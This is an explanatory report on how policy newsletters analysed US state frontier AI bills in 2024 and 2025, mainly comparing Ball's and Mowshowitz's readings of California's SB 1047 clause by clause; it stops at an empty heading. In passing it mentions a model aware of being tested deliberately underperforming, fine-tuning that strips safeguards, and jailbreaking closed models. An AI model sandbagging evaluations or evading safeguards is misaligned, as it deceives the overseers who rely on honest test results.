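# Policy newsletters and the fight over US state frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

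## The bills, the writers and the path of a state bill

When 2024 began, the United States had no general federal law on artificial intelligence, and state legislatures had started to write their own. California's Senate Bill 1047 drew the most attention. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. It would have required the developers of the largest AI models to plan and test against catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Colorado had by then enacted a law on bias in decision-making software. In 2025 Virginia, Texas and New York debated their own bills, California considered a narrower bill than SB 1047, and Republicans in Congress tried to bar the states from regulating AI.

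Much of the argument over these bills took place in policy newsletters. These are regular email or web publications, often on Substack, in which a named writer analyses legislation for specialist and political readers. None of the main writers practised law, but they read the drafts clause by clause, often published within days, and answered one another by name, so readers can now compare their analyses with the drafts they discussed.

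### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company could not tell in advance whether a law covering the "most capable" models would apply to it, so bills usually use training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers train a model by running it over large quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26 FLOP, more than twice as much.

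The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data did not count toward the cost. The two thresholds were close in 2024. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, falling prices would have left larger models outside the bill.

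What a developer does with a model's trained parameters, or weights, matters as much in these disputes as how many there are. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, and a modest amount of further training can remove its safeguards. The original developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copies. The bills and their critics often call such models "open source", though the term strictly implies more than downloadable weights. A derivative model is one made by copying, modifying or further training another developer's model. People disputed from the start how far SB 1047 should hold the first developer responsible for what the second one does.

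### Two kinds of bill

In 2024 and 2025, the term "AI regulation" was used for two different kinds of legislation. Frontier AI bills put duties on developers of frontier models to prevent or disclose catastrophic risks. Examples include California's SB 1047 and its later SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Algorithmic-discrimination bills put duties on those who build or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to prevent unlawful bias. Colorado's SB 24-205 was the model for these bills.

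SB 1047 and Colorado's act reach different people. A mid-sized employer that screens applicants with purchased software is far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold and would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it could have had to complete paperwork under Colorado's act. A laboratory training a giant model would have had duties under SB 1047 before anyone used the model. Many opponents of frontier bills said they preferred use-based regulation, which covers particular applications of AI rather than model development. Colorado's law roughly fit that description, but several of the same people disliked it too.

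| Bill | Kind | Course | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Frontier | Wiener introduced it 7 February 2024; final passage 29 August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it 29 September 2024 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Algorithmic discrimination | Introduction 10 April 2024; Governor Jared Polis signed it 17 May 2024 | Legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
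| Virginia HB 2094 | Algorithmic discrimination | Final passage February 2025 | Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it 24 March 2025 |
| Texas HB 1709 | Algorithmic discrimination | Filing December 2024 | Died without a floor vote; its author filed HB 149 instead |
| Texas HB 149 | General AI law, much narrower than HB 1709 | Filing March 2025 | Governor Greg Abbott signed it 22 June 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
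| California SB 53 | Frontier | Introduction January 2025 | Newsom signed it 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier | Introduction March 2025; passage June 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 19 December 2025 on agreed amendments; due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Preemption (displacement of state law by federal law) | The House passed a ten-year version 22 May 2025 | The Senate struck it out, 99–1, on 1 July 2025 |

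Colorado's 2024 act, which the newsletters attacked and defended for two years, was "never implemented", as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) put it in *A view from DC*, so nobody ever had to comply with it. Much of the commentary nonetheless treats it as a working law. SB 26-189 replaced most of the act with a narrower scheme that starts on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026).

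### How a California bill moves, and where its text can change

After a California legislator introduces a bill, the legislature must normally wait 30 days before acting on it. The Rules Committee in the legislator's house sends the bill to one or more policy committees, depending on its subject. A bill that costs the state money must also pass the appropriations committee. The full house then votes, and if the bill passes, the process repeats in the other house. A bill usually needs 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

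Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of existing law and the changes the bill would make, typically with a list of supporters and opponents. These analyses are one way for an outside writer's work to enter the official record. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for the June 2024 hearing, opens with a quotation from an open letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had earlier compared the bill with California's ordinary negligence rule, which makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, and that comparison became central by August.

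The appropriations stage is the least transparent. Bills whose cost exceeds a threshold, $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly, go to a "suspense file", and each committee later decides all the bills in its file in one rapid hearing. CalMatters (2025) called it an open secret that lawmakers settle the results in private beforehand and use the procedure to kill controversial bills quietly and appease powerful interests. Both committees placed SB 1047 on the file and later released it with amendments.

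FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill tracker's copy of the official history, shows every stop:

| Stage | Vote | Date of vote (2024) | New text in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | 9–0 | 2 April | 20 March, 8 April |
| Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 | 23 April | 16 April |
| Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | 16 May | 30 April, 16 May |
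| Senate floor | 32–1 | 21 May | none |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0 | 18 June | 5 June, 20 June |
| Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | 2 July | 3 July |
| Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | 15 August | 19 August |
| Assembly floor | 48–16 | 28 August | 22 August |
| Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | 29 August | none |

That makes ten amended versions in just over five months. Four were author's amendments, which Wiener made on his own initiative before a hearing. Five came from committees that passed the bill "as amended", and the last was made on the Assembly floor. The dates in the two right-hand columns sometimes differ. For example, Assembly Appropriations approved its amendments on 15 August, but the new text did not appear in print until the 19th, so for four days people argued over a bill they could not read in full.

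Press accounts disagree about the final tallies. The authoritative record for the Assembly is the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists by name 48 members in favour and 16 against. It also records members changing their votes on other bills that day with the chamber's consent, which may explain some of the conflicting numbers. Fifteen members did not vote, only two of whom were on sick leave. Because a bill needs 41 ayes regardless of attendance, not voting has the same effect as voting no but is less awkward. Seven Democrats opposed the bill and two Republicans supported it.

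If the second house changes a bill, the first can only accept the changes, reject them or send the bill to a committee of both houses. After that the text is fixed, and California's governor can only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The governor usually has 12 days to act, but 30 for the roughly 750 bills that arrive at the end of a session, according to Micheli (2024), in *CA Legislative Explainer*. SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September and he vetoed it on the 29th. The legislature then has 60 days to override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, though the California Budget & Policy Center describes overrides as extremely rare. SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of two-thirds.

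In other states, the text can still change after the legislature passes a bill. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes the following year, and Hochul used such an agreement to rewrite much of the RAISE Act after both houses had approved it. Polis signed Colorado's act while asking for revisions, and the legislature spent the next two years on them. Anyone hoping to influence a bill may therefore have a long time to do so after the floor vote.

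### The writers

Dean Ball began his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024 while working at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He moved that year to George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre long funded in part by Charles Koch's foundations. He opposed SB 1047 from its first weeks. From April to August 2025 he advised the Trump White House on AI. Brian Chau, who also opposed SB 1047, wrote the newsletter From the New World and ran Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit that campaigned against AI regulation. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with foundation and corporate donors, opposed both families of bill and was an early advocate of a federal moratorium.

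Two opponents worked in the AI industry. Andrew Ng led early deep-learning work at Google and runs the venture firm AI Fund. He joined Amazon's board in April 2024 and writes a weekly letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his teaching company, DeepLearning.AI. Jeremy Howard co-founded the free course provider fast.ai and, in late 2023, the venture-backed research company Answer.AI. He worried mainly about how regulation would affect open-weight models.

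Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional *Magic: The Gathering* player who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, supported SB 1047 but criticized parts of its drafting. He thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone, and subscribers and donors fund his very long and frequent posts. Scott Alexander, a California psychiatrist whose subscribers pay for Astral Codex Ten, also supported the bill and had a much larger general readership. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who writes Marcus on AI, backed it despite being a persistent skeptic of claims about AI's abilities. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who had earlier run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, covered the fight in Transformer and was sympathetic to frontier AI regulation. Transformer later became a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose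 funders include Open Philanthropy, a major donor to AI safety work.

The remaining writers are harder to classify. Timothy B. Lee, a reporter who had worked at the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, runs the subscription newsletter Understanding AI. He doubts the catastrophe scenarios, but he wrote as a journalist, not a campaigner. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, held that safety depends largely on how people use a model and cannot be a property of the model alone. That view is hard to reconcile with any bill that regulates models themselves.

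### Readings and forecasts

Writers on both sides accused each other of getting SB 1047 wrong, but the accusations did not distinguish between readings and forecasts. A reading is a claim about what the text of a bill requires, such as "The bill creates a Frontier Model Division," and can be checked against the version in print at the time. A forecast is a claim about what a bill would cause if enacted, such as "Developers will leave California," and can be tested only by later events.

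The bill was amended ten times, so whether a writer described it correctly depends on the date of the piece. The Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, was in the bill until August 2024, so an objection to it that was accurate in July was out of date by September. Some readings are also hard to call right or wrong. Where a bill depends on a word like "reasonable", the text narrows the possible meanings, but a court would have had to choose among them. The fair test of such a reading is whether the words could bear the meaning the writer gave them.

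SB 1047 never became law and Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so forecasts of their effects can't be tested directly. The indirect evidence comes mainly from SB 53, which is in force but requires much less of developers.

The most quotable claims usually combined an interpretation of a bill with a prediction about its effects. Someone who said SB 1047 would "ban open source" was interpreting the duties it placed on developers who publish weights, and predicting that developers facing those duties would stop publishing. The interpretation could be wrong and the prediction still right, because companies might withhold their weights out of fear of a bill that contained no ban.

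## February 2024, the first two close readings of SB 1047

Ball and Mowshowitz both published on SB 1047 within about a week of its introduction, before any committee had amended it. The version they read, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was nineteen pages long and differed a good deal from the one Newsom vetoed. Ball published first. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), he argued that the bill would hold every AI project to the precautionary principle and "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", perhaps nationwide. He added that he was not a lawyer and might have some legal details wrong.

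The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Mowshowitz's own section-by-section reading of the bill, *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), was on the forum LessWrong by 14 February. He added a reply to Ball to the piece, writing that at least one of them was "extremely mistaken about what this bill says". Ball answered the following week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024). Each of them made at least one serious mistake about the February text.

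### The bill as introduced

Most of the duties in the February text depended on a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer of a covered model could reasonably rule out that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what others might do to the model after training.

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of these harms:

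- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The harm also had to be one that "would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

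Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it could, it certified the determination to the new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. If it could not, before training it had to secure the weights, build in a way to shut down the model, write a safety and security protocol and meet several other conditions. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination. A developer that still could not make it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year.

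The attorney general would enforce the bill in civil court. Penalties could be up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The Center for AI Safety's *A New AI Policy Bill in California* described the bill as codifying the safety plans that several leading companies had already published. The centre's political arm was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, so this was the supporters' account. Mowshowitz, a more critical supporter, called the bill a good-faith effort that would do some good on balance. But he thought the penalties were too weak, disliked the plan for a public computing cluster, and was startled that a developer could still release a model after failing to establish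 its safety.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare leading models. A second paragraph of the definition added any model that fell below "the relevant threshold" on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

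Ball argued that the performance test defeated the purpose of a high compute threshold. Only companies with billions to spend could afford 10^26 operations, and the threshold might exclude even GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But the performance test also covered anyone who matched such a model with less computing, which is what open-source developers try to do. He pointed out that almost every week new open models were matching GPT-3.5, the leading model of late 2022, with a small fraction of its parameters. He concluded that the bill applied "to startups as well as large corporations".

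Mowshowitz counted at most three existing models that could plausibly qualify (GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude) and had doubts about Claude. He wrote that no open-weight model was close to OpenAI's level, and that the companies that might one day have to worry, Mistral and Meta, were not small startups. Ball replied that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

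Much of this disagreement arises because the definition required "similar performance" without making clear what the model had to be similar to. The standard could be fixed at the performance achievable with 10^26 operations in 2024, or it could rise every year with the best models available. Mowshowitz took it to mean as good as the current state of the art. *California’s SB-1047* (2024), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper, likewise described the test as performance similar to that of a state-of-the-art foundation model. Ball's argument depends on the fixed standard. Senate Judiciary Committee staff, analysing the amended text of 20 March, quoted a definition that explicitly made the comparison with a 2024 model, so the drafters apparently meant what Ball thought they meant. The staff still found the definition unclear, since nobody could tell who would choose the benchmarks. They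 also reported that one of the references to 2024 was left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to delete it. Taken literally in the February text, that reference would have limited the compute test to models trained in 2024.

Under the fixed standard, Mowshowitz's count was probably too high. Wiener told the committee that the largest models trained so far had used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. If so, the bill covered no model that existed in February 2024. But a fixed standard gets cheaper to reach over time. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), another law firm's alert, put the cost of training a model at the threshold at more than $100 million. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance each year, and the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year (both rates are illustrative), matching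 a $100 million model of 2024 would cost $35 million in 2025, about $12 million in 2026 and about $4 million in 2027, which a well-funded startup can afford.

Mowshowitz was right that the bill reached at most a handful of companies when he wrote, and Ball was right that it could reach startups within a few years. Ball's first post wrongly claimed that it already did. His second post made the claim about the future, which is much easier to defend. The legislature later dropped the performance test, a change that Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, counted as a severe loss.

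### Whether a developer could train first and certify later

Ball saw the positive safety determination as the precautionary principle written into law. In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. He thought applying the principle before training was especially unreasonable, because developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores fairly well but not every specific ability it will have.

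Mowshowitz did not think the bill barred developers from training models they could not show to be safe in advance. "But no one is saying you cannot train," he wrote, "unless I am missing something?" As he read it, such a developer would wait and certify the model after the training run. He called this an escape clause and asked whether anyone was seriously objecting to it.

Ball's reply to Mowshowitz left out the strongest evidence for his side, paragraph (9) of the pre-training duties. It required a developer without a determination to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained "an unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities of the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm. Ball had quoted the paragraph in full in his first post, but in his reply he quoted only paragraphs (1) to (3) and referred to the rest as "much more". Mowshowitz's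 own list of the main pre-training duties also omits paragraph (9).

Even so, paragraph (9) was weaker than the precautionary principle. It barred training only if an unreasonable risk remained after the developer put its protections in place, and the developer made that judgment first. Failing to make a determination did not by itself bar anything. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups later told the Senate that the bill created a catch-22, because developers could not train a model without testing it or test it without training it. Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make the finding. They expected most developers to conclude before training that they could not, and then to train under the protective duties.

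Ball also got the order of the bill's requirements wrong. He described a developer working through the protective duties for months or years, then choosing between certifying the model and training it. The bill imposed those duties only on developers that had not certified their models.

Mowshowitz also argued that the standard was mild because any model behind the frontier could get a positive safety determination automatically, with a developer qualifying as soon as someone else had a substantially better model. The bill's shortcut was narrower than that. The new model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that either had a positive safety determination itself or was an uncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". If the leading companies trained their best models without determinations, as the committee staff expected, the companies behind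 them would have had no qualifying model to compare theirs with. Mowshowitz distrusted the shortcut anyway, having worried earlier in the same post that developers might hold their scores down on purpose, that a model aware of being tested might do the same, and that benchmarks might not measure what matters.

### Covered guidance

A developer without a determination had to "implement all covered guidance". The bill defined covered guidance as "any of the following": applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Frontier Model Division; industry best practices, along with safety standards that were "commonly or generally recognized" among academic or nonprofit experts; and applicable standards from standard-setting organisations.

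Ball stressed that the developer had to follow all of these, and implied that they might contradict one another. Mowshowitz replied that "the law does not work that way". He said California would build on NIST's work, expect companies to follow industry best practice, and decide which outside standards were applicable.

Ball was right about the wording. "Any" determines what counts as covered guidance, and "all" makes everything that counts compulsory. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee read the March text, which kept the same definition, the same way and called the language "arguably overly vague". The bill gave no state office the job of sorting applicable standards from the rest, although Mowshowitz supposed it did. The Frontier Model Division could issue its own guidance, but that would have added to the guidance that had to be followed.

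Ball still overstated how many standards the bill covered. He paraphrased the NIST item as "anything recommended by NIST", leaving out the word "applicable". A single nonprofit's recommendations would have counted only if experts commonly or generally recognised them. If two recognised standards had truly conflicted, a court would probably have found a way not to require compliance with both, though the bill gave it no rule for doing so.

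Behind this clause was a disagreement about how to read bills. Mowshowitz thought critics like Ball wrongly assumed that the state enforces laws exactly as written. If it did, he wrote, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball said he knew of no other practical way to analyse legislation. If officials do enforce laws selectively, he argued, the important question is who has that discretion, and a young company can go bankrupt in the litigation that settles what a vague clause means. The bill's closing sections, which Mowshowitz passed over as boilerplate, lend Ball's argument some support, since one of them directed courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

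### Perjury

Ball's literal reading of the bill was less accurate on criminal liability. Ball wrote that a developer "who is wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony", whether or not that person had anything to do with the harm. The bill required a developer that made a positive safety determination to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury that specifies the basis for that conclusion". It did not define perjury, so the state's existing definition applied.

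Under the California Penal Code's *Section 118* (2024), a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true a material matter "which he or she knows to be false". The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), directs jurors to acquit a defendant who believed the statement was true, even if that belief was mistaken. An engineer who tested a model honestly, reported the results accurately and drew the wrong conclusion would therefore not have committed perjury, but an executive who certified that a model had passed a test, knowing it had failed, could have gone to prison.

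However, section 125 of the California Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood (*Chapter 5. Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury*, 2007). The 2025 jury instruction still cites it. Someone who certified flatly that an untrained model would have no hazardous capability, without knowing whether that was true, would have run a real risk of perjury. But the bill asked for the grounds on which the developer could *reasonably exclude* a possibility, not for a flat statement, so a careful signer could have set out the evidence and its limits.

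Ball repeated that being wrong was perjury under the bill and could mean four years in prison, which is indeed the maximum. He wondered whether the provision would stand, since perjury usually requires knowingly false testimony and forecasts are uncertain. But the provision already included that requirement, which limited what it punished rather than threatening its validity. Mowshowitz had not mentioned perjury in a post that promised to go through the bill closely. Ball was right to complain about that, because a supporter's summary of a developer's burdens should include any criminal exposure, however narrow.

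A developer could still have faced civil penalties for an honest error, because one that relied on an *unreasonable* determination remained bound by all the duties it thought it had escaped. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored risks or weaknesses in testing that another developer of a comparable model, or certain official and expert bodies, had already identified. By the 20 March version, Wiener had added protection for good-faith errors that a developer promptly reported. In September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the jail claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill, though it also noted the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. The legislature had by then removed the perjury penalty.

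### Derivative models

Mowshowitz wrote that people who build on other developers' models were "fine by default". He argued that the bill left nearly all open-weight work unaffected, because almost all open-weight models are derivatives of a few originals. The February text supports his claim about people who modify models. It counted any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model as a derivative, and it made the original developer responsible for the safety determination, the pre-training duties and the release safeguards. Ball wondered whether a person who fine-tunes Meta's Llama has trained a model "entirely independently", which would mean the model was not a derivative. The better reading is that a fine-tuned Llama is a modified copy of Llama. Ball was willing to assume that Mowshowitz was right.

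The bill placed responsibility for derivatives on the original developer. Before releasing a covered model without a determination, that developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and to prevent anyone from creating a derivative that was then used to cause one. It also had to set "reasonable requirements" for the developers of derivatives, so licence terms might have bound them even though the state required little of them directly. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it or a derivative to cause a critical harm.

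Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model, and a stranger fine-tunes it on a collection of weapons manuals. The stranger's version is a derivative, so the stranger would have had few duties under the bill, but the company would have had to anticipate that kind of modification. "Fine by default" is true of the stranger, but Mowshowitz's summary says very little about the company. Ball answered that the freedom to make derivatives is worth little if nobody can lawfully release an original model. That is true, but it is an objection to the bill only if the bill would have prevented such releases.

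The definition also set no limit on how much further training a derivative could receive. A company could in principle have taken a small open model, spent far more training it than the original developer had, and still called the result a derivative. Later amendments dealt with this.

### The wastewater plant

Ball used an example to argue that no developer could honestly make a positive safety determination. A hacker tells a language model, in broken English, that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email. The hacker adds a malicious link, fakes the real director's address and sends it. Ball had GPT-4 write both the broken English request and the polished email. He asked how a developer could rule out such an attack without knowing how well every plant in the state protects itself against phishing.

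A wastewater plant very plausibly counts as critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. But the bill also required at least $500 million of damage from a single incident or several related ones, and an email that might collect some passwords at one plant falls far short of that. In Ball's example, the hacker would still have to get from an office account into the equipment that runs the plant, and then do enormous damage with it, without further help.

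The demonstration also fails the "significantly more difficult" test, which compared the hacker's task with the same task done without access to a *covered* model. Without one, he could still use a weaker model, copy a real password-reset notice or ask a friend with better English. By Ball's own account, open models had already reached the level of GPT-3.5, which could write a password-reset email well. GPT-4 itself was probably not covered. The demonstration therefore shows that a capable model can help with a crime, which nobody disputed, but not that the model has a hazardous capability. A much better candidate would be a model that could find unknown flaws in the control systems of hundreds of utilities and exploit them for someone with no training.

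The same wording shows why Ball's comparison with Apple fails. Apple could never guarantee that nobody would use a MacBook to do harm, but the bill did not require such a guarantee from AI developers. Mowshowitz was right that Ball had imagined this requirement, but he understated how demanding the real one was. A developer had to exclude the possibility that a model *might come close* to a hazardous capability, with a safety margin, including abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Whether an attack on infrastructure can do $500 million of damage also depends partly on the defenders, about whom an AI company knows little, so that part of Ball's objection still holds.

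### Whether the bill outlawed open-source models

The February text had no ban on open-source AI. It defined the term, and then used it only to set up an advisory committee, whose tasks included advising on tax credits for developers of open-source models that were not covered. What the bill did to an open model depended on where the model fell:

- A model outside the definition of a covered model had no safety duties. Every open-weight model available in February 2024 belonged here.
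- A covered model with a positive safety determination could be published. The bill had no separate rule against releasing its weights.
- A covered model without a determination could be published only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Ball's claim is persuasive only for models of the last kind. He wrote that the release rules would make it "impossible to open source" such a model, and quoted the duties to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model or its derivatives. His quotation begins just after the words that introduce those duties, "Implement reasonable safeguards and requirements to do all of the following". Omitting "reasonable" makes the duties look absolute, when the word would have led a court to ask what a developer could sensibly do.

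The bill might still have discouraged developers from releasing open weights, because a developer cannot keep safeguards on downloaded copies. The duty to guard against unsafe modification also began before training and continued until the developer could make a determination. A developer that had failed to rule out a hazardous capability would have found it very hard to defend publishing the weights. The shutdown requirement was less of an obstacle than later critics believed, because it covered only copies within a person's custody, control or possession. Mowshowitz noticed this limit with some disappointment, and it made him doubt that the requirement would work when it was really needed.

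Mowshowitz argued that people who called a safety question a ban were conceding that open models were unsafe and that nothing could fix them. This argument works against a developer who wants to publish a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but not against one whose model is harmless and who cannot prove it to the required standard before release. The two writers each had a different one of these developers in mind.

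In his second post, Ball conceded that he should have written "new open-source *foundation* models", meaning originals and not the many derivatives. This narrower claim is still a forecast about how many future open models would be powerful enough to be covered and too risky, or too uncertain, to certify. On "possibly throughout the United States", he had said he could not tell whether the bill applied only to California companies or to any model distributed in the state, and the bill's definition of a developer does not settle the question.

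| Clause | Ball | Mowshowitz | February text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Catches startups as well as large companies | At most three existing models | More than 10^26 operations, or "similar performance" | Mowshowitz was right for early 2024. Ball could be right within a few years if the standard was fixed |
| Positive safety determination | Precautionary principle before training | An escape clause; nobody is barred from training | Training allowed without a determination, but not if an "unreasonable risk" remained | Ball overstated the rule. Mowshowitz missed the clause that could stop training |
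| Covered guidance | Developers must follow every source | Only what California finds applicable | "Implement all covered guidance" | Ball was right about "all", but exaggerated how much it included |
| Perjury | Being wrong about safety is a felony | Not mentioned | Certification "under penalty of perjury" | Ball was wrong about honest mistakes. Mowshowitz should have covered it |
| Derivative models | Little use if nobody can release an original (second post) | "Fine by default" | Few duties for the modifier; the original developer must guard against misuse of derivatives | Mowshowitz was right about modifiers, and left out the burden on original developers |
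| Hazardous capability | A phishing email shows that nobody can exclude it | The bill does not demand a product that can never do harm | $500 million of damage or comparable harm, "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | The email does not qualify. The standard was still demanding |
| Open-source models | "Effectively outlaw" all new ones | Bans no existing open model | No ban; strict conditions on covered models without a determination | False as a reading. Plausible as a forecast about the most powerful future open models |

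## May to July 2024, the objections spread and the bill is narrowed

SB 1047 met little resistance in the Senate. The California Chamber of Commerce was an early exception. On 3 April it called the bill's requirements "infeasible" on its news site and singled out the safety determination that developers had to make before training (CalChamber, 2024). Online opposition grew from late April. Soon after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, Brian Chau ended a post on From the New World with a list of eight readings on it, including a 29 April post from Jeremy Howard's company Answer.AI, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, and commentaries from two think tanks, R Street and the Foundation for American Innovation.

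### What Chau and Ng added

Chau, writing as a campaigner, claimed that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". He cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra imprisonment. But the estimate was for people convicted of perjury, which does not include making an honest prediction that turns out to be wrong.

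Chau's argument about derivative models was newer. The bill's definition of a derivative included a model combined "with other software". Chau imagined a model writing a harmless introductory email, which a criminal then sends out with a link to malware. He argued that the model and the malware together would be a derivative, so the developer could be liable for the crime. He was right that the definition covered combinations, but like Ball with his wastewater plant, he ignored that the bill required mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which one email with a bad link doesn't cause.

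Andrew Ng objected to regulating models at all. After the Senate vote, Ng (2024) distinguished in *Blenders Versus Bombs* between a technology, which is a tool with many uses, and an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng wrote that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. His argument drew on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of safety.

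The analogy exaggerates the bill, which required reasonable safeguards against a short list of catastrophes. Ng's technical point is harder to answer, because nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning an open-weight model until it no longer refused dangerous requests, and even closed models could be jailbroken with carefully written prompts. A developer told to take reasonable precautions could fairly ask which ones worked.

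Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the general argument for use-based regulation at a town hall that Transformer's *Wiener* reported. He said the harms in the bill were already crimes, but that this would not stop a terrorist organisation with a powerful model. Ng's approach works best when the person misusing the model can be identified and deterred, but Kagan was worried about people who could not be deterred.

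Other critics focused on the Frontier Model Division. Ball devoted an essay to it, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. Chau warned that its "unelected bureaucrats" could direct criminal liability and "change regulatory standards at will". The claim about liability was wrong, because the Division could only advise the attorney general, who alone could sue. The claim about standards had some basis, because developers without an exemption had to follow the Division's guidance, so it could in effect add to their duties without a new law.

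### Wiener's letter of 20 May

The day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that "a flurry of posts on social media" over the previous few weeks had "led to a lot of dialogue". He called some of the posts thoughtful and others inaccurate or inflammatory. Since the attention began, he had met people from startups, universities and the open-source community, and he was considering changes to the bill's definitions of covered model and derivative model.

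Both definitions changed sixteen days later, so the letter is good evidence that online criticism affected the bill. It is much weaker evidence that any particular newsletter did. Wiener did not name a writer, and "the past few weeks" does not include Ball's posts in February. People on social media may have been repeating Ball's arguments or making their own.

In the letter, Wiener also said he had rejected licensing, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. He wanted the bill to cover only "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI added beyond what people could already do with tools like Google, and he cited work by Stanford and Princeton researchers for this idea. The Princeton researchers were probably Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Ng was citing against the bill.

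Wiener's summary was wrong on one important point, its claim that "SB 1047 doesn't ban training or deployment of any models." The version then in print still required developers to refrain from training a covered model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and it had a similar rule for release. He would have been right to say that the bill did not ban any model for its size alone.

### The June amendments

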